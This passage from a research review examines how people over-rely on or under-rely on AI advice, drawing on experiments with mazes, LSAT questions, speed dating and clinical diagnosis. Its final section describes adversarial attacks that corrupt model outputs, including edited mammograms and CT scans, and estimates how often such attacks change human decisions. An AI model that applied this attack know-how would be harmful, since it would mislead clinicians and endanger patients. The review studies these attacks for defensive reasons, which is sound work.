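Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account's prediction about benefits by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved. People overrelied less when they were paid more and when they saw the path. Unlike the experiments on stakes in the previous section, this one varied both the stakes and the ease of checking. But the researchers tested the two effects separately, so it is unclear whether money made more difference to people who could check easily.

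The researchers also measured how much people would pay to avoid effort. In the last study, 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until both options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They evidently noticed which explanations saved them work, as the cost-benefit account requires, but it is less clear that they deliberately weighed effort against benefit each time they accepted a wrong suggestion.

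The 15 people who saw the highlighted path turn blue after it crossed a wall never accepted a wrong suggestion, so overreliance disappeared in that group. However, a real system that could detect its own illegal moves would have no reason to suggest them. The explanations in the maze studies were also unusual because they exposed every mistake, but in Haduong and Smith's study, ChatGPT's explanations of hotel reviews supported whichever verdict it was given.

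Dividing a task into smaller steps can also make checking easier. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tests a workflow that does this and shows people each step. Good decisions at the intermediate steps were critical to the workflow's success. A person who accepts a mistake at one step may carry it into the final answer. The workflow did not change people's trust in the AI. Participants who were more inclined to trust automation in general switched to the AI's answers more often and had a lower RSR.

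### Explanations from language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, provides more recent evidence than the trip, map and maze experiments, which did not test advice from large language models. The paper tested students on two kinds of puzzle, finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes and answering logic questions from the LSAT. Each student answered ten questions, with AI advice that was right on six of them.

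The researchers gave different groups of 20 students different forms of advice, including these four:

| Task and form of advice | Accepted right advice | Replaced wrong advice with the right answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, with a language model's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Shapes, with a probability for each option | 76% | 38% | 60% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62% | 28% | 48% |
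| LSAT, with a language model's explanation | 89% | 48% | 72% |

Students working alone got 25% of the shapes right, and advice more than doubled that, but adding an explanation did not improve accuracy significantly over showing only the AI's answer. For the LSAT questions, the language model's explanation helped people accept right advice and correct wrong advice. The group that saw this explanation was the only one to do better than the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

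Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate a written explanation of shapes back into an image. The maze results fit this idea, since written directions were much harder to use than a line on the maze. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanation of the shapes and ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanation, so differences in quality could account for some of the contrast between those two tasks.

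To correct an error, a participant had to reject the AI's answer and also find the right one, which was difficult when each shape puzzle had eight options. Some participants who didn't correct an error may therefore have rejected the AI's answer but chosen another wrong one. Even so, students with the LSAT explanation corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

In a smaller study of 27 students solving the shape puzzles, explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

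The earlier finding that people adopted the AI's answer less often when they were initially more confident also comes from this study. The analysis covers 206 trials in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right.

The result fits the idea that hard tasks increase reliance by lowering self-confidence, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers used only difficult puzzles, so they could not compare reliance on hard and easy tasks. They also decided on this analysis after the experiment, and all 27 participants were master's students in technical fields. More capable language models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and they may make different mistakes and explain them more persuasively.

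### What people do when time is short

Time pressure increases the downside of checking, because time spent on one decision leaves less for the next. Suppose a physician has ten minutes. Copying a model's advice takes ten seconds per patient and gives the right decision 80% of the time, while checking it takes 20 seconds and gives the right decision 90% of the time.

| | Patients seen | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
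|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Checking its advice | 30 | 27 | 3 |

Copying the AI's advice leads to more wrong decisions than checking it, but also helps more patients. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, copying has the higher net benefit, 36 against 24. If a wrong decision does three times as much harm, checking has the higher net benefit, 18 against 12. More overreliance under time pressure is therefore not always a sign of poor judgement.

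In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had participants act as doctors and choose a medicine for each sick alien, using a list of symptoms and rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and some had no AI. A final group had a random mixture of the three.

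In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation immediately relied more on wrong advice and answered faster than people in the other groups. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, suggests that habits formed under pressure can last. The timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. People changed their behaviour when they first faced a timer, and largely kept the new behaviour after the timers had gone. In both experiments, a person's overreliance in the first half predicted their overreliance in the second. Among people who received the mixture in the larger experiment, only those who seldom followed wrong advice did better than both the AI and people working alone.

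Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how long people had to study a problem at first and how long they had to make a final decision. People with longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI's suggestions. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

The difference may be explained by when participants saw the AI's answer. Cao and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer by then and generally kept it, which was easiest with little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues showed the recommendation from the start, so accepting it took the least effort. Time pressure may therefore push people towards whichever answer they have first, which would reduce reliance in a sequential design and increase it in a concurrent one.

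Haduong and Smith put a time limit on one set of hotel reviews, and people could lose money on another. Pressure improved the way people used advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others.

Most experiments on time pressure study cases where the person and the AI disagree, but a hurried person may also fail to question an answer on which they agree. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in pathology, where specialists study tissue samples for signs of disease. It treats the problem as a form of confirmation bias, in which an AI's error seems to confirm a similar mistake by the specialist. The researchers expected that time pressure, which is common in pathology, might strengthen the bias by leaving specialists less capacity to think. RAIR and RSR would not detect such errors because they leave out cases of initial agreement.

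### Making people think first

If people copy advice because it saves effort, a designer can try to remove that advantage, for example by making them answer before they see the advice or wait for an explanation. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task about the nutritional content of meals. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Swaroop and colleagues add that people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others, so forcing functions may be least useful for people who are disinclined to think hard.

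The cost-benefit account helps to explain the mixed result. People who have to answer first have already made the effort that copying the AI would have saved, so they have less reason to copy it. But they know no more about whether the AI is right in that case, and they may just become more attached to their own answer, right or wrong. Similarly, Johnson's low-stakes participants kept more of their own answers when they took longer.

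Making people think also takes time, which matters most when they are in a hurry. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the advice to the person and the task. A system could show a recommendation immediately when it is likely to be right, and otherwise ask the person for their own answer first. The exploratory results suggest that delaying the recommendation could improve accuracy among people who often follow wrong advice, but the researchers did not test an adaptive system.

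Such a system needs some way to predict its own mistakes. Cohen and colleagues tried one on the answers that students had already given to the shape puzzles. They used the AI's answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than its second choice, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they did not test the rule on new participants. It would probably have worked less well on the LSAT questions, where the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

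## How reliance changes over repeated interaction

People who use a model regularly see some of its successes and failures, which can change how much they rely on it next time. A physician who defers to a model on Monday may overrule it on Friday because it missed two tumours in between, even if Friday's scan is no easier to read. Several researchers therefore treat reliance as something people update after each outcome.

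### A simple updating rule

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, give each person a reliance score that changes after every case:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest evaluation

The latest evaluation depends mainly on how well the model seems to have done. α is the weight given to the person's existing reliance. The person defers to the model if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise gives their own answer.

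Suppose α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and a physician starts with a score of 0.8. The physician rates a poor result from the model at 0.3 and a good one at 0.9.

| Case | Score before | What the physician does | Evaluation | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Defers | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Defers | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Answers alone | 0.9 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.676 | Answers alone | 0.9 | 0.721 |
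| 5 | 0.721 | Defers | | |

The physician defers on both cases where the model does badly and answers alone on both where it does well. The score depends on the model's past results, so it poorly predicts whether the next piece of advice is wrong. The score recovers only because the physician keeps looking at the model's diagnoses while answering alone. Someone who stopped consulting the model would have nothing new to evaluate, so their reliance could stay low even if the model improved. An attack that causes obvious errors can therefore also reduce later reliance.

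Fan and colleagues chose this rule for a simulation and did not fit it to people's behaviour. In their full version, the evaluation also depends on self-confidence, stakes, complexity and time pressure. Some of their assumptions are doubtful. They assume that higher stakes always reduce reliance, but experiments have found effects in both directions. They also say that reliance may rise with complexity and then fall, but their formula uses the square of complexity, which only rises.

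The rule omits other things that could matter more. It weights errors and successes equally, lets first impressions fade quickly, and assumes that people can always evaluate the advice.

### Whether errors count for more than successes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it forecast better than a human. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable, especially for someone who expected perfect forecasts, but switching to a worse forecaster is a mistake.

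*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites an experiment with a simulated factory in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. This could occur even if people give errors no extra weight, because reliance that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. Under the updating rule, a physician with a score of 0.8 loses 0.10 after a poor result but gains only 0.02 after a good one, although both evaluations have the same weight.

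Giving errors extra weight would require a lower α after poor results. If α were 0.6 after a poor result and 0.8 after a good one, the physician's score would fall to 0.60 and then 0.48. The physician would then need four good results, not two, before deferring again.

An AI's error can also make people rely on it more. In the chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, participants blamed themselves for the AI's failures and became more likely to accept its next suggestion. An updating rule that tracks only the AI's performance cannot produce this result, because it leaves out what people conclude about themselves.

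### First impressions and stated accuracy

Under the updating rule, the starting score soon has little effect. With an α of 0.8, it accounts for 11% of the current score after ten cases and 1% after twenty. Late errors also lower the final score more than early ones. A physician who starts at 0.8 and sees three poor results and seven good ones ends with a score of 0.83 if the poor results come first and 0.60 if they come last.

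Nourani and colleagues (2020) varied the order in which people saw an image classifier's errors while keeping its overall accuracy the same. Subject experts who saw errors early formed a bad first impression, which lowered their trust over the session. Experts who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they lacked the knowledge to spot its errors, so the order of those errors probably mattered little to them.

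If people who saw the errors early have a lower average over the session, that does not by itself contradict the updating rule, because an early fall in trust affects more cases. A better test is whether they still trust the classifier less at the end.

People may also form an impression of a model from what its developer says, before they see any results. Yin and colleagues tested this with 1,994 people, who predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. They answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 of the 40 events, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

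Before this screen, people who had read a higher stated accuracy switched to the model's prediction more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between people in how often they switched. After the screen it explained only 1.4%, but the effect was still statistically significant.

The size of the remaining effect depended on the model's record and on the gap between the stated accuracies. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% still led to more switching than one of 60% after people learned that the model had got all 20 events right, but there was no significant difference after they learned that it had got only 11 right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were 50% and 90%, and with this wider gap, stated accuracy made a difference even when the model had got 11 right. The model's record also affected reliance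 at both stated accuracies.

It can be rational for a model's stated accuracy to keep influencing people after they have seen 20 of its predictions, because 20 cases are weak evidence. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of them right. Yin and colleagues also repeated the stated accuracy beside every prediction, so people did not have to remember it. The experiments therefore show that people combine a developer's claim with what they observe, rather than clinging to a first impression.

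To test the effect of stakes, the first experiment also gave half of the participants a 10-cent bonus for each right answer. The bonus had no significant effect on how often they followed the model.

### When people never learn the outcome

The updating rule requires an evaluation after every case, but people often don't find out whether the advice was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without this feedback judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them.

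Their first experiment also used speed dating, with 301 people and no feedback. In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 events and mostly given the same answer. The model was right on 14 of these events for every group, but it agreed with the majority of pilot participants on 8, 14 or 20 of them, depending on the group. All groups then saw identical advice on ten events that people were less sure about.

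People who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often on these ten events. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, although its accuracy had been the same in every group.

Agreement is useful evidence only if a person is usually right. For yes-or-no questions, if a person is right with probability p, a model is right with probability q and their errors are independent, then:

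chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A physician who is right on 90% of scans will agree with an 80% accurate model on 74% of them and with a 60% accurate model on 58%, so comparing answers can help the physician tell which model is better. A physician who is right only half the time will agree with either model on 50% of scans, so the comparison won't help. If the errors are not independent, agreement can mislead, since a model that shares the physician's mistakes will seem better than one that could correct them.

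In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 events, which was either 50% or 80%. Their reliance then depended on this accuracy, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer had a significant effect of its own. Among people who saw 80%, those who had agreed more often seemed to follow the model slightly less, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

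Lu and Yin suggest that people used the model's accuracy to judge their own. Someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model on half of a set of yes-or-no questions must have got between 30% and 70% of them right, and agreeing on 80% of the questions raises that range to between 60% and 100%. People who often disagree with a model that turns out to be accurate therefore have reason to trust themselves less.

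A third experiment varied how confident people were on the questions where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on questions they felt sure about reduced their reliance on it, but only if they had also agreed with it on other questions they felt sure about. This result is less secure because the groups ended up with different amounts of agreement, and Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants to make them comparable. Excluding people based on what they did during the experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

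### Trust as a hidden state

The updating rule treats everyone with the same score in the same way, and it has them either defer or not. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead assume that a person is in one of several states of trust, which researchers cannot observe directly. Three states fitted their data best. Their approach, a hidden Markov model, estimates:

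- the chance that a person starts in each state, given their background and the first task
- the chance of moving between states, given the last outcome and the current task
- the chance of accepting advice in each state, given the same information

Researchers can then infer a person's state from what the person does. In a simplified example with two states, suppose a physician accepts 90% of advice in a high-trust state and 40% in a low-trust state, and that both states are equally likely at first. If the physician rejects a diagnosis, the chance that they are in the high-trust state falls from 50% to

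(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%

Li, Lu and Yin tested the model on 245 people who judged whether 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's advice was right for 15 of the 20, and people learned after each decision whether they had been right. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one.

The researchers fitted the model to some participants and used it to predict the others' decisions. It predicted individual decisions better than every alternative they tried, including a more elaborate version of the smoothing rule fitted to the same data. That version sometimes did as well at predicting the share of the group that would accept advice. Average reliance can therefore change smoothly even when individuals' reliance changes abruptly.

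The fitted model also gives some support to the idea that errors affect trust more than successes do. After accepting advice, people were about 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to drop to a lower state if the advice was right than if it was wrong. But right advice did not make them more likely overall to move to a higher state, so success seemed to protect existing trust more than it built new trust. Trust was also slightly more stable when errors had more serious consequences.

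After accepting advice, people in the lowest state were an estimated 23 points less likely to move to the middle state if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. This is difficult to explain, because the reverse would make more sense if the states were simply levels of trust. Li, Lu and Yin labelled the states "low", "medium" and "high" by how often people in them accepted advice, so the states may partly reflect something else, such as people's confidence in their own answers. People also saw the advice before they answered, so those who would have given the same answer without it counted as accepting it.

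*When To Seek Help* (2024) applies a similar approach to robots. It models people who supervise a robot that can either attempt a task alone or ask for help. The model has only two levels of trust, and the difficulty of the task can affect both a person's trust and whether they let the robot continue.

### Learning to reinterpret confidence scores

People can also learn from experience when to rely on a model. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people could learn what an AI's confidence scores meant. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence score, and judged whether the choice was right. They then learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

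The AI was right half the time in every group, but its scores followed one of four patterns.

| Pattern of scores | When to judge the AI right | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

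People adapted well to an overconfident or underconfident AI, where they only had to raise or lower the confidence score at which they trusted its advice. When the scores were reversed, people had to treat high confidence as a sign of error. In that group, 44% got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers used the following equation:

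log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's displayed confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to c. A negative w means they treat high confidence as a bad sign. After each round, both b and w change in proportion to the gap between v and the actual outcome.

On average, people started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, so when the AI displayed 90% confidence, they put its chance of being right at about 89%. If the AI was wrong, the gap between this estimate and the outcome was 0.89. The change in w is the learning rate multiplied by this gap and by log(0.9 / 0.1), which is 2.2. Among people who mastered the reversed scores, the average learning rate for w after an error was 0.50, enough to reduce w from 0.69 to about −0.29 in one round. Among those who did not,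 the average was 0.015, which would reduce w only to 0.66.

By the end, the people who had not learned to use the reversed scores had an average w close to zero, which means they had mostly stopped taking the scores at face value. This would at least protect them from following confident errors.

The learning rates also suggest that an AI's errors do not always affect trust more than its successes. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after the AI was wrong (a rate of 0.46) than after it was right (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after the AI was right (0.51) than after it was wrong (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal how the AI's confidence scores are misleading.

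The task made learning unusually easy because participants got immediate feedback, and an ideal observer could have judged the AI's answers correctly 97% of the time from its scores alone. Participants also had no answer of their own to defend, and they judged the AI's answers without deciding whether to act on them.

Half of the participants finished within about nine minutes. The experiments by Yin and colleagues, Lu and Yin, and Li, Lu and Yin were also short online tasks, so none of these studies shows how reliance develops over weeks or months of using a language model. Over that time, people might forget what they have learned or get into the habit of checking less. Developers also replace their models, and someone who has learned to discount one version's confidence may wrongly discount the next version's.

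### Learning which advice to follow

A reliance score summarises a model's whole record in one number, but the model may do well on clear scans and badly on blurred ones. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes learning such differences with a second algorithm, a contextual bandit. This kind of algorithm uses information about the case to choose among options, then adjusts its later choices according to the reward it receives for each choice. The one in the paper takes in the details of the case and the person's and the AI's answers, then estimates the best answer. It marks any answer that matches its estimate as one to trust.

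Henrique and Santos measure success by how much reward a team loses through trusting the wrong answers:

loss = reward from the best possible decisions − reward the team received

They tested the method by replaying decisions from earlier experiments. In one, endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos, with advice from an AI. Each correct diagnosis earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. Over 8,619 diagnoses, the endoscopists scored 5,979 with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have scored 6,303. The best of three bandit algorithms scored about 7,858, which reduced the loss relative to a perfect score from 2,640 points to about 761.

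Nobody in these experiments saw the bandit's recommendations, so the results do not show that it would improve people's decisions. People would still have to decide whether to rely on the bandit, just as they do with the original AI. The method also needs the outcome of each decision straight away, so missing outcomes are a problem for it as they are for people.

The bandit's results on the data from Lu and Yin's first experiment are probably inflated. The 9,030 decisions come from 301 people who all judged the same 30 speed-dating events. Each event came up about 100 times in random order, and the bandit learned the results as it went, so it could have memorised the answers. Its best version was right about 96% of the time, compared with 64% for people with advice, which is suspiciously high for predicting whether strangers want a second date. Another version was right only 40% of the time.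 A different algorithm did best on each of the three datasets, so someone using the method on a new task would not know which to choose.

### A simulation of overreliance in groups

People can also learn how much to rely on AI by watching others. Biswas (2026) explored this with a computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated users either solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer without checking it, or checked it first. Users who checked learned how good the answer was, while those who accepted it unchecked got weaker evidence that made the AI look better than it was.

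When simulated users learned only from one another's results, their levels of trust became more alike, but average overreliance did not change. Overreliance rose when Biswas made using AI without checking it more attractive to users who saw their neighbours doing so. At the strongest setting of this effect, the share of users who checked fell from 29% to 0.2%.

A simplified equation in the paper shows how this kind of imitation could feed on itself. If u is the share of people who use AI without checking, it settles where

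u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the pull of seeing others not check, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how consistently people choose the more attractive option. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the share of people who don't check can settle at about 7% or about 93%, depending on where it starts. In the full simulation, where users differed from one another and changed over time, checking declined gradually as the social pull grew, and the two separate outcomes did not appear.

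Biswas then tried to restore checking in a simulated group with a poor AI and hard tasks, where only 4% of users checked. Letting users see when others checked raised that share to 100%. Weakening the influence of unchecked use raised it to 17%, and making checking easier raised it to 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier.

This ranking depends heavily on the settings. Biswas made the influence of seeing others check more than three times as strong as that of seeing others not check. At weaker settings, checking recovered only partly. The simulation shows that imitation could produce widespread overreliance if people behave as Biswas assumes, but it doesn't measure how strongly real people copy their colleagues. That would require an experiment that varies whether people can see their colleagues checking the AI's answers.

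## When a corrupted model output becomes a wrong human decision

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes a model produce a wrong or misleading output. That output is already a wrong decision if the model acts by itself, but when a person decides with the model's help, the attack changes the outcome only if the person adopts the wrong output. An attack can also do harm later if its visible errors lead people to ignore a model that is usually right.

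In the earlier example of 100 scans, the model was right on 80. Suppose an attacker reverses its output on all 80. The physician's first answer was right on 60 of these, and if they keep 70% of their right answers against wrong advice, they will get 42 right. With correct advice, they would have got 72 right. The attacker has therefore corrupted 80 outputs but changed 30 final decisions. In 18 of them the physician gave up a right answer, and in the other 12 they kept a wrong answer that correct advice would have led them to change.

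### From wrong advice to wrong decisions

The same calculation works for any task with two options. Let p be the chance that a person's first answer is right. When the advice is wrong, the final answer is right only if the person was right at first and kept that answer (RSR), so:

error rate with wrong advice = 1 − p × RSR

When the advice is right, the final answer is wrong only if the person was wrong at first and did not switch (1 − RAIR), so:

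error rate with right advice = (1 − p) × (1 − RAIR)

The damage from turning right advice into wrong advice is the difference between the two, which simplifies to:

damage = p × (1 − RSR) + (1 − p) × RAIR

A corrupted model output can make people give up right answers and miss corrections that a correct output would have offered. Compared with having no advice, only the right answers they give up are a loss.

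As an illustration, suppose that p is 0.7 and take the median RAIR and RSR from Johnson's experiment with invented diagnoses.

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with wrong advice | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Error rate with right advice | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Damage | 0.59 | 0.67 |

At low stakes, about 59 of every 100 successful attacks on the model would change the final decision, and at raised stakes about 67 would. These figures are only illustrative, because p is assumed and the differences in RAIR and RSR between the two groups were not statistically significant. The classifier's errors were also ordinary mistakes, and an attacker might produce more convincing or more obviously absurd ones.

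The assumed value of p has little effect on the damage. If p were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the low-stakes error rates would fall to 0.62 and 0.04, but the damage would still be about 0.58, because Johnson's participants switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When people switch about equally often in both cases, the damage is roughly the rate at which they switch. Being better at the task lowers their errors with both kinds of advice, but an attack on the model still changes just as many of their decisions.

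The formula also assumes that people who agree with the model keep their answer and that the attack doesn't affect their first answer. The second assumption fails for some attacks on medical images.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers can directly measure how much wrong advice harms decisions by giving people both correct and incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

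| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with only right suggestions would have missed the difference between them. Experience helped people resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. If those mammograms were also harder to read, some of the gap would have appeared without any advice.

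In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so false marks may also influence very experienced readers even though their figure did not change.

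Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the drop there was about 23 percentage points.

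In a trial summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), predictions from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working without AI. A standard model that explained its predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

These experiments are useful evidence about attacks even though nobody attacked a model in them, because a clinician who sees only the wrong advice cannot tell whether a mistake or an attacker produced it.

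### Two human checks on a model's output

Little research on adversarial attacks has examined human factors. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They classified none of the nine as being about the effect on decisions. Their search relied on keywords and text similarity, so it may have missed some papers.

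In one proposed framework, a person assesses whether to rely on the model for the task and whether its output seems good enough. Together, these two assessments lead to four possible outcomes.

| Does the person rely on the model? | Does the output seem good enough? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person adopts the output |
| Yes | No | The system uses a fallback, such as a safe default |
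| No | Yes | The person checks the output and accepts it |
| No | No | The person uses their own answer |

A corrupted output therefore takes effect only if it passes the second assessment. Suppose an attack makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit. A driver who relies on the car may not look at the sign, but may still notice the car speeding up and brake. The framework improves here on the damage formula, which does not distinguish between someone who never looked for an error and someone who looked but couldn't find it.

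In the first assessment, the person combines the model's past performance with four other factors:

other factors = −w₁c + w₂e^(−k) + w₃o² + w₄s

Here c is self-confidence, k is risk, o is complexity and s is urgency. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each one matters. A higher total means more reliance.

The self-confidence term fits the experiments well, since more confident people generally take less advice. The urgency term fits only some of them, because time pressure may make people keep an answer they have already given.

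The risk term, which falls as risk rises, is harder to defend, because Fan and colleagues report in their own literature review that people become more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences. Its shape is also questionable. Raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the term by 63% of its value at k = 0, while raising k from 4 to 5 lowers it by only about 1% of that value. The formula therefore gives far more weight to the step from a trivial task to a slightly risky one than to the step from a dangerous task to a deadly one.

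Fan and colleagues describe reliance that rises and then falls as tasks become more complex. The complexity term, o², does not fit this pattern because it only rises as o goes from 0 to 1, whereas a term such as o − o² would rise and then fall. Their review also mentions studies with the opposite pattern, in which trust was lowest for moderately complex tasks, so it is unclear which curve would be right.

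The mathematical analysis of attacks sets the sum of self-confidence, risk, complexity and urgency to zero, so these factors do not affect its results. This makes the effect of past performance easier to study, but the analysis cannot support the paper's broader claim that the four factors change where attacks succeed. In the paper's simulation, more attacks did not do more harm, because the simulated person came to rely on the model less.

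They also assume that an attack can deceive the model but not the person's own judgment. They cite two papers for this, but both titles describe altered images that affect people as well as models.

### When altered scans mislead the radiologist too

Some attacks add invisible noise to a medical scan. The scan looks the same to a radiologist, who therefore has a fair chance of noticing that the model's diagnosis doesn't match it. An attacker may instead change what the scan shows.

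In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested a diagnosis model on mammograms that software had edited to add signs of cancer to healthy images or remove them from cancerous ones. The model had correctly diagnosed 363 of the original images, and editing reversed its diagnosis on 251 of these (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer reversed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them did so in 209 of 319.

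The researchers then showed five breast-imaging specialists 436 images, half of them fake, and asked whether each was real. The specialists next studied 100 real images beside their edited versions, with the differences displayed, and judged a new set.

| Years of experience | Fakes identified, before and after training | Real images identified, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
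| 13 | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
| 12 | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 7 | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |

The share of fakes identified is misleading by itself, because someone who called every image fake would identify all of them. The radiologist with 13 years' experience identified more fakes after training but also mistook more real images for fakes, so they seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from fake ones. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The least experienced radiologist was close to guessing even before the training.

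Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for diagnoses, so their results don't show how often a radiologist would have adopted the model's wrong answer. The radiologists also knew that some images might be fake, which would make them more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. But they had no access to the patient's history or earlier scans, which might have exposed a fake.

In an experiment described by Ben-Gurion University, three radiologists diagnosed 70 altered and 30 authentic CT scans. They misdiagnosed 99% of the scans with added lung cancers and 94% of those with cancers removed. SecurityWeek reports that after the researchers told the radiologists about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% and 87%, respectively. The altered scans also fooled a lung cancer screening model every time.

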